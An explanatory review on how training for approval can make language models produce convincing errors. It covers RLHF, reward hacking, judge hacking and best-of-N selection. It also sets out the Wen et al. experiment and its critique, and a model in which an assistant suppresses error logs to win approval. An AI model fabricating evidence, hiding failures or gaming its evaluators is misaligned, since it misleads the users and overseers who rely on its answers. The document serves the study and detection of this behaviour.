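# Detecting AI outputs optimized to seem persuasive rather than to be correct

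## What it means for an output to be optimized to persuade

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn partly from approval. People or other models compare their answers, and training makes the preferred kind of answer more common. An answer can win approval without being correct. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which a model answered a question about what happens when funds move towards open-access journals, which readers can use for free. The model had just been through RLHF, the usual form of training on approval. It chose the wrong option, that publishers would end up with more money, and supported it with what looked like quotations from the source passage, including an estimate that open access would add $1.7 billion a year to the British economy. The evaluator, who had three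 minutes and the full passage, wrote "Agree!" and pointed to the statistics. Wen and colleagues class that evidence as fabricated. Even if the estimate were real, a gain to the national economy would not show that publishers earn more. Before RLHF, the same model had picked the same wrong option, but with a vague argument and no figures.

A convincing error is a wrong answer that the evaluator accepts as correct. The evaluator is the person or model that decides whether an output is correct. The practical problem is to find features that reliably appear when a model has been trained to produce answers the evaluator accepts, rather than features that merely look suspicious.

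### How approval becomes a training signal

Pretraining on a very large body of writing teaches a language model to continue a passage. Supervised fine-tuning, a shorter round of training on answers that people wrote, then teaches it to respond to questions. Fine-tuning is limited because there is often no single right answer to imitate for tone, tact or helpfulness, and people find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) note in their survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses such comparisons.

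Annotators see a prompt with two answers and pick the better one. From many thousands of picks, developers train a reward model, often a language model whose last layer they have replaced with one that outputs a single number, the reward r. The standard assumption, known as the Bradley-Terry model, links the number to the pick:

P(annotator prefers A to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t))

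A one-point lead for answer A means a 73% chance that the annotator prefers it, and a two-point lead means 88%. Training adjusts the reward model until these probabilities fit the annotators' recorded choices. During the reinforcement learning that follows, the language model writes answers to a set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and each update makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers usually subtract a penalty for drifting far from the starting model, because otherwise the language model may exploit weaknesses in the reward model instead of improving.

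Truth affects this procedure only through the annotators' choices. In an example from Liu and colleagues, someone asked who the president of South Africa was. One answer was "Jacob Zuma". The other named Cyril Ramaphosa, added that political positions can change and advised checking a recent source. The annotator preferred the second answer. They may have chosen it for the correct name or for the careful tone, but the recorded choice is the same in either case.

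In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), a model replaces the human annotator. The lower price is a large part of the appeal. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) says a human comparison costs a dollar or more and a model's costs less than a cent. A model that grades outputs is called a judge, and a prompt can be enough to make one. In the prompt that Lambert reprints from the chat benchmark MT-Bench, the judge is given a question and two answers and must return a verdict of A, B or tie. Accuracy is one of six qualities the prompt lists, along with others such as depth and creativity. Other set-ups show the judge a single answer and use its verdict, accept or reject, directly as the reward.

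Lambert's rule of thumb is that human feedback has high noise and low bias, and model feedback has the reverse. Bias is the worse problem for persuasion because random mistakes tend to cancel over many updates, while a model can learn to exploit a consistent one. The judge's mistakes can be crude. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* reproduces a fluent solution, accepted by a larger model acting as judge, in which a small model 57 steps into training adds 5, 8 and 28 and gets 31 instead of 41.

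Showing that that answer is wrong requires a gold label, a record of correctness more trustworthy than the evaluator's verdict. For the reading questions that Wen and colleagues used, three to five people working without a time limit had settled the right option. For their programming tasks, a program counted as correct if it passed all of its tests, of which there were 34 on average. Labels of this quality usually cost too much to use for large-scale training, so developers train models to maximize a proxy reward, a score that stands in for correctness. Reward hacking is raising the proxy reward without achieving what it was meant to measure. When the proxy is a judge's verdict, this is called judge hacking.

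### A fact about where the text came from

An output is optimized for persuasion to the extent that training or selection favoured it for the approval it would win rather than for being correct. Selection can do this without any further training of the language model. In best-of-N sampling, the model writes N answers to one prompt, a reward model scores them, and the user sees only the one with the highest score. If one of sixteen answers argues smoothly for a mistake, and the reward model gives smooth arguments the highest scores, the user sees that answer. The language model could have written the same words without any selection.

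The definition concerns how a text was produced, which may not be detectable from the text itself. A model with no approval training can produce a convincing error by chance, and an optimized output can be correct, as it often will be where annotators know the subject. Wen and colleagues also ran the reverse experiment, rewarding a model only for correct answers to reading questions. It answered more of them correctly, but its explanations were generally unconvincing and led evaluators to mark themselves unsure.

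Optimization to persuade also comes in degrees. Most chatbots have had some form of preference training, so a yes-or-no answer tells a user very little. The important measure is how much more the training has increased acceptance of a model's answers than their correctness. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) studies an extreme case, in which models are rewarded for changing someone's beliefs. Commercial training doesn't have this aim, so Wen and colleagues distinguish unintended sophistry, which is skill at misleading evaluators that arises from ordinary training, from intended sophistry, which researchers induce to study it.

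### One output, or a whole model

Someone reading a single answer wants to know whether to trust it, while a developer wants to know whether the latest training run has made the model better at getting people to accept its errors. These questions call for different evidence, but studies often treat them as one detection problem.

The developer's question is easier to answer because it allows a comparison over time. Every ten steps of training against a judge, *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) has the model answer each of 100 test problems twice and counts the outputs that belong to a given type, are wrong by the gold label and pass the judge. It measures hacking as the rise in this count since step 0, so errors the judge accepted before training do not count. Suppose the judge accepts 10 wrong answers out of 200 at the start and 50 later on. About 40 of the accepted errors are new, but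 nobody can say which ones, because any of the 50, read alone, might be the sort that was there from the beginning.

The cause of a shift must also be identified, and a useful comparison is a second run that uses the gold label as the reward. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026), a model with 1.5 billion parameters gained about five percentage points of accuracy under the gold reward but did not improve under the judge's. Its lack of progress was therefore specific to the judge's reward. A model a third that size made no detectable gain under either reward, so its result is not evidence against the judge.

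A method for flagging single outputs has to work without a gold label, since with one the output could be checked directly. Even a classifier that performs well may not be detecting persuasion. If it separates a model's outputs before training from those after, it may be detecting length or layout, which RLHF also changes. If it catches wrong answers, it may catch them equally well in a model that was never trained for approval. Either classifier could still be useful.

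### Errors, guesses, flattery and lies

Outputs optimized to persuade are most easily confused with honest errors. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal et al., 2025) defines inaccuracy as holding a false belief, and takes a model's belief to be the answer it gives consistently when nothing in the prompt pushes it toward another. An honest error is not shaped by what the evaluator will accept. This distinction is hard to apply to a single case, such as the sum that came to 31. Small models often get sums wrong, but this error appeared in the middle of a training run that rewarded any answer the judge accepted. Only the rate of such errors across the run could distinguish a slip from a learned habit.

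*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces hallucinations, which are plausible falsehoods, to guessing, which training and most benchmarks reward over admitting uncertainty. Rewarding guesses is also a kind of optimization, but a benchmark with an answer key rewards only correct guesses, whereas an evaluator without one may reward a guess that merely looks right. It is hard to tell which kind of optimization led a model to invent evidence. Wen and colleagues saw fabrication both before and after RLHF, though RLHF changed how convincing evaluators found it. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* attributes the fabrications of its persuasion-trained models partly to deception and partly to hallucination. An invented statistic is therefore good evidence that an answer is unreliable, but it does little to show why the model invented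 it.

*When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (Li, Barry and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a response is sycophantic only if the user has signalled a belief, preference or self-image, the response shifts towards it, and the shift reduces accuracy, scrutiny or proper correction. The open-access question contained no such signal, so the evaluator there faced persuasion without sycophancy. Persuasion and sycophancy can also occur together. In April 2025, an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o produced replies that endorsed a user's claim to be both "god" and a "prophet". Lambert notes that preference data which overweights support relative to accuracy can reinforce such behaviour, so it is plausibly a product of optimizing for approval. However, the replies hardly argue for anything, and a test built on questions with gold answers would miss them.

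Ren and colleagues define a lie as a statement that departs from the model's own belief, made with the intent that someone accept it as true. Optimization for persuasion requires neither the belief nor the intent, since a training update can make a persuasive phrase more likely whatever the model would say under neutral questioning. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) describes a case between sincerity and lying. It borrows the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's notion of talk that aims to sway an audience with no regard for truth, and measures the correlation between a model's claims and its beliefs. A correlation near +1 indicates sincerity, and one near −1 indicates systematic lying. When the correlation is near 0, the model is neither sincere nor systematically lying, and a lie detector that looks for contradictions between claims and beliefs might miss it.

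Good explanations also persuade, and they should, but they should do so by helping the evaluator accept more correct answers and fewer wrong ones. The same style of explanation can do this in one setting and fail in another. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 model judges on questions about images, keeping the candidate answers fixed and varying the explanations. One judge, GPT-5.6 Luna, was better at telling right answers from wrong ones when they came with explanations. On a separate dataset, explanations made the same judge too ready to accept answers.

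### Measuring an evaluator's mistakes

Telling those two effects apart takes more than a count of approvals. The hit rate is the share of correct answers that the evaluator accepts, and the false positive rate is the share of wrong answers that the evaluator accepts. Signal detection theory, a framework from the psychology of perception, turns the pair into two other numbers:

d' = z(hit rate) − z(false positive rate)

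c = −½[z(hit rate) + z(false positive rate)]

Here z is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function, so z(50%) is 0 and z(80%) is about 0.84. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) describes the model behind the formulas, in which an observer says yes whenever the evidence passes a threshold. Discriminability, d', is the distance between the evidence for correct answers and the evidence for wrong ones, in units of their spread. The decision criterion, c, is the threshold's position relative to the midpoint between the two, and a lower c means the evaluator accepts answers on less evidence. The formulas assume that both kinds of evidence have the same spread.

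If 60 of a model's 100 answers are correct, an evaluator who accepts 80% of the correct answers and 30% of the wrong ones accepts 48 correct and 12 wrong answers, so 80% of the accepted answers are correct. If training then raises the acceptance rate for wrong answers to 70%, the evaluator accepts 48 correct and 28 wrong answers. The correct share falls to 63%, although the model still gets 60 answers right. The number of accepted answers rises from 60 to 76, which a developer without gold labels would read as progress. The last row of the table shows a different change, in which the evaluator becomes more willing to accept any answer, right or wrong.

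| Evaluator | Accepts correct | Accepts wrong | d' | c | Correct among accepted | Verdicts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 80% | 30% | 1.37 | −0.16 | 80% | 76% |
| Wrong answers more convincing | 80% | 70% | 0.32 | −0.68 | 63% | 60% |
| All answers more convincing | 91% | 50% | 1.37 | −0.68 | 73% | 75% |

The last two rows have the same criterion, and only d' shows that the evaluator in the middle row has nearly lost the ability to tell right from wrong. The damage in the last row is harder to notice, because overall accuracy falls by only one point while accepted errors rise from 12 to 20. Cai and colleagues found this pattern in practice. With explanations attached, their judges' average accuracy fell by less than two points, but their rejection of wrong answers fell by 12.5 to 13.8 points.

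Figures from different papers need to be compared with care because the papers define their measures differently. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) counts a hit when the overseer rejects a flawed answer, so a lower c there means the overseer rejects answers more readily, whereas here it means the overseer accepts them more readily. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* divides accepted errors by all outputs, so its rate can rise just because the model gets more answers wrong. Wen and colleagues guard against a related problem by computing false positive rates only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

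Detectors usually return a score, and studies commonly summarize their performance with the AUROC, the chance that a random positive case scores above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The AUROC needs no threshold, and *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) points out that it also needs no assumption about the shape of the distributions. Its value depends on what the study counts as positive, which may be a wrong answer, an accepted wrong answer or any output of a trained model. It doesn't reflect how rare the positives are. Suppose 5 outputs in 100 are convincing errors, and a detector catches 80% of them while raising a false alarm on 20% of the rest. Under the equal-spread assumption its AUROC is about 0.88, but 19 of its 23 flags will be false alarms.

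## Why training for approval can produce convincing errors

Developers who use RLHF do not intend to produce convincing errors, but Wen and colleagues argued that such errors should be expected, then tested the argument on real evaluators. The argument distinguishes three rewards. The first is correctness, which developers want. The second is approval, which is all an individual evaluator with limited time can give. The third is a proxy for that approval, usually a reward model fitted to past verdicts, and training maximizes this proxy.

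Hurried evaluators miss subtle mistakes and tend to approve assertive or long answers. A reward model trained on their judgments is likely to pick up the same tendency. Training reinforces whatever raises the reward model's score, and exploiting this tendency may be easier than finding better answers. The people who later check the answers have much the same weakness as the original evaluators, so their approval can rise too, with little or no gain in correctness.

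Training for approval doesn't always produce convincing errors, because each step can fail. The proxy must score some wrong answers above correct ones, and the language model must be able to find those answers. Approval must also rise by more than correctness does, since better answers also get more approval. The most doubtful step is that a trick that works on the proxy must also work on people, because the model is trained directly against the proxy and not on the judgments of the people who will later read its answers.

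Many tricks that raise an automated score don't fool people. Wen and colleagues cite a summarizer that was trained to maximize ROUGE, a score based on word overlap with a reference summary, and ended up writing barely readable text. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) reports that reward models' preference for vague or jargon-heavy versions of an answer differed from people's by more than 50%, while for structured versions the gap was about 15%. A model that learns to be vague because a reward model favors it may just annoy its readers. Structured layout is a better candidate for misleading them, because people's preference for it is closer to the reward models'.

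### When picking the highest score backfires

Even a shared weakness need not do harm. A small model of best-of-N sampling shows when it does. Suppose half of a language model's answers are correct and a judge gives each answer a score. Scores of correct answers follow a normal distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation 1, and scores of wrong answers follow one with mean 0 and the same standard deviation. By Bayes' rule, an answer with score s is correct with probability

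P(correct | s) = 1/(1 + e^(0.5 − s))

The probability that an answer is correct is 62% at a score of 1 and 92% at a score of 3. The same probabilities apply to the winner of a best-of-N contest, because the losers' scores carry no further information about whether the winner is correct. Although the judge prefers the wrong answer 24% of the time when shown one correct and one wrong answer, increasing N still raises the winner's accuracy, which approaches 100%.

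If the noise follows a Laplace distribution with scale 1 instead of a normal distribution, extreme scores are more common. Above a score of 1, the ratio of correct to wrong answers stays fixed at e to 1, or about 2.7 to 1. Selecting for even higher scores therefore can't raise the chance of a correct answer past e/(1 + e), or about 73%.

Selection does damage only if the noise differs between correct and wrong answers. If scores are again normally distributed, but those of wrong answers have a standard deviation of 2, the odds that an answer with score s is correct are 2·exp(s²/8 − (s − 1)²/2). The probability that it is correct peaks at 70% at a score of 4/3 and falls to 14% at a score of 4. The table gives the resulting accuracy of the selected answer.

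| Answers sampled | Equal normal noise | Equal Laplace noise | Wrong answers vary more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 63% | 61% | 59% |
| 16 | 86% | 73% | 40% |
| 100 | 93% | 73% | 11% |

If the noise is the same for correct and wrong answers, it can weaken the one-point advantage of correct answers but not reverse it, so selection never takes accuracy below the initial 50%. Accuracy collapses in the last column because most of the highest-scoring answers are wrong, even though the judge still gives correct answers higher scores on average. This could happen if most wrong answers are clumsy but a few are exactly what the judge likes.

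Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, worked out the general version. With normal scores, selection first helps and then hurts if correct answers have the higher mean (μ) and wrong answers the larger standard deviation (σ). The trouble begins at roughly

n* = exp[(μ_correct − μ_wrong)² / 2(σ_wrong − σ_correct)²]

For the last column of the table, this gives about 2 samples, close to the true peak at 3. If wrong answers had a standard deviation of 1.25 instead of 2, it would give about 3,000, so a slight excess of spread may never matter in practice.

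Real reward models often meet the condition. Yano and colleagues scored 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 pairings of a problem with a model, and in about 71% of pairings, correct answers had the higher mean score and wrong answers had the larger spread. Yet overall accuracy kept rising as the number of answers to choose from grew. With one reward model, it rose from 33% with 32 answers to 39% with 8,192, although it fell from 16% to 5% on the problems classed as reward hacking. On some problems, accuracy presumably starts to fall only with more answers than were tested. A larger spread also doesn't always mean more high scores. On grade-school maths problems, all six reward models' scores for wrong answers had a longer tail at the low end than at the high end, so part of the extra spread came from answers that scored too low to be selected.

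### Overoptimization, and what its curves measure

Reinforcement learning can go further than best-of-N selection because it changes what the model writes. The classic measurements of both come from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Human labels were too expensive, so Gao and colleagues replaced the human annotators with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. They used its preferences between pairs of answers to train smaller proxy reward models, ranging from 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a language model against each proxy and tracked its score from the gold model.

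They measured optimization by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which expresses how far the model's distribution of answers has moved from where it started. With d as the square root of that divergence, the gold score R followed two simple curves:

best-of-N: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here α sets the initial gain and β sets the later loss. Under best-of-N, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β), then declines while the proxy score keeps rising. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using runs with up to 1,000 samples, then tested it with up to 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so the gold score started to fall only after more optimization.

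Ordinary noise cannot explain the decline. If the proxy score is the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise, then each extra point of proxy score brings an expected gain in gold score of

Var(gold) / (Var(gold) + Var(noise))

This can be small but is never negative, as in the "equal normal noise" column above. Gao and colleagues mainly blame answers that drift outside the range of the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy will keep rewarding length after extra length stops helping.

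In these curves, the gold model stands for the annotators, so a falling gold score means that people would like the answers less. The curves therefore do not show persuasion, in which approval would have to hold steady or rise while correctness fell. Gao and colleagues say that their set-up leaves out the mismatch between labels and what people really want, including cases where labellers choose an option that only appears to match their intent. Their results support the premise that training finds the flaws in a proxy, but do not show whether people share those flaws.

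Later work has mostly extended the same curves. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model, when GPT-4's verdicts replace the gold score. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) showed that, in theory, the usual penalty on KL divergence offers protection if extreme errors in the reward are rare enough. If the errors are heavy-tailed, a model can reach an arbitrarily high reward while being no more useful than the one it started from. The reward models they measured looked light-tailed. Best-of-N appears safer here because *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) proves that it avoids the severe form of this failure for one broad class of heavy-tailed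 rewards.

More preference data helps, but slowly. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) derived a ceiling on the achievable gain that grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted KL divergence. When data is the limit, doubling the ceiling requires raising M to about its fourth power. The predicted dependence on M fitted experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and 600 to 300,000 comparisons well. But extra comparisons only bring the proxy closer to approval, so they remove exploits that people would have rejected but not those that people accept.

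### What the evaluator cannot see

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses the gap between approval and correctness when evaluators see only part of what happened. In its model, the evaluator forms a belief about the rest and prefers whatever seems better under that belief. With unlimited comparisons, RLHF then favours the behaviour that looks best to the evaluator, which may differ from the best behaviour.

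In one example, an assistant has installed graphics drivers and can then try to install CUDA, software for running computations on a graphics card. The evaluator sees only a log. The drivers alone are worth 1 point. A successful CUDA installation raises the total to 11, and a failed one lowers it to −4. The assistant can also hide a failure by suppressing error messages, which lowers the total to −5 because the user dislikes not being told. The installation works half the time. When the log does not mention CUDA, the evaluator thinks it equally likely that the assistant never tried to install it or that it tried and hid a failure.

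The evaluator therefore values such a log at −2, the average of 1 and −5, which is better than the −4 for a visible failure. Installing openly is worth 3.5 points on average, and the evaluator values it correctly. Installing with errors suppressed is worth only 3, but the evaluator values it at 4.5, so RLHF selects suppression. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, meaning that the evaluator overestimates the behaviour's result more than that of the truly best behaviour and also rates the behaviour higher. The definition does not require the assistant to intend anything.

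A more suspicious evaluator would help here. With these values, RLHF chooses the open installation once the evaluator puts the chance of a hidden failure above five in six. But suspicion can also lead to a worse result. Suppose the installation works only 10% of the time and the evaluator is 90% sure that silence means a hidden failure. The best course is to stop after the drivers, which is worth 1 point, but the evaluator now values the silent log at −4.4. An open attempt at CUDA is worth −2.5 and the evaluator values it correctly, so RLHF selects the attempt, which mostly serves to prove that the assistant hid nothing. This is called overjustification, where the evaluator underestimates the result by less but the result itself is worse.

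Lang and colleagues prove that a behaviour that earns the most approval but is not truly best must show at least one of these two failures when compared with a truly best behaviour that approval would not select. The proof requires that the same events always produce the same observations. The theorem describes the result of perfect training, so it does not estimate how far a real training run will go. It also assumes that the evaluator does not know how the assistant behaves. An ideal reasoner who knew exactly how it behaves would judge correctly on average, even from a silent log.

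Someone reading a long answer under time pressure is in a similar position, because passages they have no time to check are effectively hidden from them. A confident argument that omits its weak step resembles the suppressed error message. Overjustification would look more like an answer padded with unnecessary evidence. Elaborate support is an ambiguous sign, because a model can also add it to a correct answer to convince a suspicious evaluator.

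### Which features training leaves behind

The same reasoning predicts what a detector will find. In an idealized version of RLHF, which Aouad and colleagues also use, training multiplies the probability of each answer by an exponential function of its reward. If a feature of the text adds a fixed amount to the reward whether or not the answer is correct, and nothing else in the reward depends on that feature, then training multiplies the odds of the feature by the same factor in correct and wrong answers.

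Suppose evaluators like a feature, such as an exact figure, that appears in 60% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones. If half of all answers are correct both before and after training, an answer with a figure is at first correct 67% of the time. Training that multiplies the odds of including a figure by nine raises the two rates to 93% and 79%, so an answer with a figure is then correct only 54% of the time. The presence of a figure would now help to tell the trained model from the untrained one, but it is a much weaker sign of correctness. It is still not a sign of error, because figures remain more common in correct answers.

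Training for approval makes features that evaluators dislike less common. Suppose visible self-contradiction appears in 20% of wrong answers and 5% of correct ones. If training divides the odds of a contradiction by nine in both groups, the rates fall to 2.7% and 0.6%. A contradiction is still a good reason to doubt an answer, but a detector that relies on it now misses 97% of the errors.

Features that evaluators neither reward nor penalize are more promising, since training changes them only as a side effect. They stay useful until a developer adds the detector to the reward, because training then penalizes them. Some faults are also hard to train away because the wrong answer depends on them. For example, better presentation does not correct a wrong sum, and an evaluator who skips the arithmetic never penalizes it. In theory, detectors should therefore work better when they use information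 the evaluator did not have or did not check. A detector built from the faults that evaluators noticed before training should catch a smaller share of errors afterwards.

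## The main RLHF experiment with human evaluators, and its failed replication

Only an experiment with people can show whether the tricks a model learns from a proxy also work on its readers. Wen and colleagues ran one with about 150 hours of human evaluation and presented it at the machine learning conference ICLR 2025. They concluded that standard RLHF makes models better at misleading people. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) found faults in the training code that put part of this conclusion in doubt.

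### Two tasks and three rewards

The reading questions came from QuALITY, a dataset built on passages that average about 5,000 tokens (very roughly 4,000 words). Wen and colleagues cut each question's four options to two, the correct one and the most popular wrong one, and the model had to choose between them and argue for its choice. The programming problems came from APPS, a collection of algorithmic puzzles, and the model had to solve them in Python.

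Both models had about 7 billion parameters, which was small even in 2024. The team fine-tuned Llama 2 on 531 answers with arguments for the reading task, and DeepSeek-Coder on 2,148 reference programs for the programming task. These fine-tuned models served as the baseline. Reinforcement learning then trained them further against one of three rewards:

- For reading, a task-specific reward model imitated people's verdicts on arguments that other people or GPT-4 had written. It learned from 8,525 examples, and the people who supplied the verdicts had no time limit.
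- Also for reading, a general reward model learned from 38,716 comparisons on Chatbot Arena, a site where users put a prompt to two models and pick the better answer.
- For programming, the reward was 1 if a program passed the two simplest APPS tests for its problem and 0 otherwise. The simplest tests were the ones that most baseline programs passed.

The programming reward simulates how people check code. In a pilot study, evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 tests per program and avoided complicated inputs. In the main study, their verdicts correlated at 0.59 with the two-test reward, almost as high as the 0.63 correlation between evaluators. Their verdicts correlated at only 0.49 with the gold label, so passing two easy tests predicted approval better than correctness did.

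Thirty-five people evaluated the reading answers. They were native English speakers from the freelancing site Upwork, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering evaluated the programs. The team had hired 45 people for the reading task and 20 for the programming task, then dropped those who did badly on ten warm-up items, including reading evaluators who agreed blindly with the model. Those who remained were probably harder to fool than those who were dropped.

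Evaluators had three minutes to judge an answer to a reading question, with the passage available, and ten minutes to judge a program. They could run the program on their own tests. They did not know which model had written an output, and nobody saw the same question twice. They rated their confidence that the output was correct on a five-step scale from 0% to 100%. Only ratings above 50% counted as approval, so "unsure" counted as rejection. Evaluators earned more money for correct verdicts.

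Each dataset contributed 250 questions. The baseline and trained models were both right on 100 of them and both wrong on another 100, and only one model was right on the other 50. When calculating overall rates, the team reweighted the verdicts to recover the natural mix. The false positive rates use only the questions that both models got wrong, so they are based on about 100 questions for each comparison.

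### What the evaluators accepted

| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming, two-test reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Change in correctness | little or no gain | −1.8 points | little or no gain |
| Wrong verdicts | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| False positive rate | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

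Approval rose in all three settings without a matching gain in correctness. The top three rows also reveal which answers gained approval. Approval counts accepted correct answers plus accepted wrong ones, while the error rate counts accepted wrong answers plus rejected correct ones. It follows that

change in accepted wrong answers = ½(change in approval + change in errors − change in correctness)

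With the general reward, accepted wrong answers rose by 9.3 percentage points as a share of all outputs and accepted correct answers by 0.1, so almost all of the rise in approval came from wrong answers. In programming, assuming correctness did not change, accepted wrong programs rose by about 14 points and accepted correct programs did not rise. With the task-specific reward, accepted wrong answers rose by about 11 points and accepted correct answers fell by about 5. Evaluators in that setting ended up doing worse than chance, with an error rate of 58.5%.

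A lower decision criterion alone would have raised acceptance of correct answers too, so the evaluators mostly lost discriminability.

Chance is also a poor explanation. Each false positive rate is based on about 100 questions, so the standard error of a difference is around 7 points, while the observed differences are 18 to 24 points. Error rates also rose for 71% of evaluators with the task-specific reward, 76% with the general reward and 90% in programming. Tests on these individual changes gave p-values of 0.003, 0.003 and 0.049, respectively. The programming result is the least certain by this measure because it is based on ten people. None of these figures accounts for variation between training runs.

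The evaluators had not become lazy either. Readers used their full three minutes for both models. Programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests, which were also more varied. Readers marked more wrong answers as correct with 100% confidence. In programming, the increase was mainly at 75% confidence, perhaps because these evaluators knew how easy it is to miss a bug in a hard problem. The payment scheme discouraged evaluators from answering "unsure", so these confidence levels are not true probabilities.

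The evaluators always had an argument from one model or the other, so the results don't show how well they would have done with the passage alone.

### How the wrong outputs changed

Wen and colleagues read the evaluators' explanations to find out why they had accepted more errors. The evaluators had often dismissed the baseline's invented evidence as nonsense or irrelevant, but they found the trained model's invented evidence convincing.

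The trained model also got better at selecting real evidence. In one story, the Belphins rule the Earth, and the question is whether they are robots or an alien race. They are robots, but both models chose the alien race and quoted the story in support. An evaluator objected that the baseline's quotation did not rule out robots. The trained model's selection emphasized that the Belphins came from beyond the stars, and it satisfied the evaluator who read it. Checking such quotations against the story would not expose the error, because the argument's fault is what it leaves out.

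The trained model's arguments were also more consistent. On one question, the baseline argued for option A and then moved to evidence for B, and the evaluator noticed the switch. The trained model argued for a single wrong option throughout. Its causal reasoning could also be faulty, but the faults were subtler than the baseline's, which evaluators often recognized.

In programming, wrong programs from the trained model had fewer helper functions (the short named pieces programmers divide code into) and higher cyclomatic complexity (the number of independent paths through a program). One problem gives a list of 1s and −1s and asks whether the numbers in various stretches of it can be rearranged to add up to zero. Rearranging the numbers doesn't change their total, so only the total matters. The baseline put its reasoning in a small function that looked only at the two ends of a stretch, and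 the evaluator could easily see the mistake. The trained model wrote nested loops and conditions with no helper function. Its evaluator gave up on following the logic and wrote tests instead, and the program passed them all. On the full set of APPS tests, the trained model's program passed 26.8% and the baseline's passed 58.3%.

This was a common pattern. Wrong programs from the baseline typically failed the first test an evaluator wrote, while those from the trained model could pass all three to five of the evaluator's tests. These tests weren't used in training, so the model had learned something more general than how to pass two particular tests. It was not much more general, though, because the evaluators' tests were easy in the same way as the tests used for the reward.

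Evaluators also used a shortcut of looking for lines likely to crash on unusual inputs, such as code that reads the previous two entries of a list without checking that they exist. In a problem about giving change to a queue at a cinema, the baseline's program had this flaw and the evaluator caught it. The trained model's program was also wrong but had no such line, and it passed five tests.

Most of these changes fit the theoretical expectation that training removes the faults evaluators notice. Self-contradiction and crash-prone code became rarer, and the remaining errors took longer to find. However, these observations are of limited use for detection. The team measured helper functions and complexity across many programs, but its account of the arguments relies on evaluators' comments and chosen examples, without rates for each kind of fault. Consistency alone can't serve as a warning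 sign, because good arguments are also consistent. Complex code is a better candidate, but the comparison covers only wrong programs. If training made correct programs equally complex, complexity would show that a program came from the trained model but wouldn't help identify errors.

### Training on correctness instead

To test whether reinforcement learning could have caused these effects regardless of the reward, Wen and colleagues ran the reverse experiment in both tasks, using the gold label as the reward. Evaluators judged 160 of the 250 questions in each dataset.

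Correctness rose in both tasks. Approval rose slightly or fell, and the false positive rate increased much less than it had under the proxy rewards. In programming, the evaluators became more confident, and their confidence tracked correctness better. The difference in results therefore came from the reward. The dispute over the study is about which property of the proxy rewards was responsible, and this control can't show that.

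### Stories cut too short to answer from

Chandna and colleagues wanted to extend the experiment to AI feedback. They first ran the original code on the reading questions with the general reward model. The reward rose and accuracy fell slightly, as in the original experiment, but about 98% of the trained model's answers were the same letter, A in some runs and B in others. The baseline that came with the original code already chose B 88.5% of the time.

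A model that answers every question with the same letter will be right about half the time if A and B are correct equally often. In the original experiment, accuracy with this reward was about 52% before training and 50% after. Nobody could have noticed the fault from a single answer, and the evaluators had no reason to look for it. Counting how often the model chose each letter would have exposed it without any gold labels.

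The cause was a length limit in the code, which cut every story after 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average passage. Some cutting was unavoidable because Llama 2 can take in at most 4,096 tokens, but the code's limit was far lower. To measure the effect, Chandna and colleagues gave GPT-4o the full and shortened versions of each story and asked whether the shortened one was enough to answer the question unambiguously. For about 86–88% of questions, it was not. GPT-4o seems a fair judge, since it chose the correct option more than 90% of the time when given the full story.

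The two reward models could not make up for the missing text, because during reinforcement learning they received the question, the two options and the model's argument, but not the story. The task-specific reward model was also trained without the stories. Without the story, an invented quotation looks the same as a real one, so a model could gain reward by sounding convincing but not by being faithful to the text. An appendix table in the original paper lists the task-specific reward model's inputs, and the passage is not among them. The main text doesn't discuss the omission and describes the pipeline as standard.

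Programming had a milder version of the problem. The code cut problem descriptions off at 384 tokens, which affected 30–35% of them, and limited programs to the same length. Such a tight limit could encourage dense code, one of the changes that made the programs hard to check.

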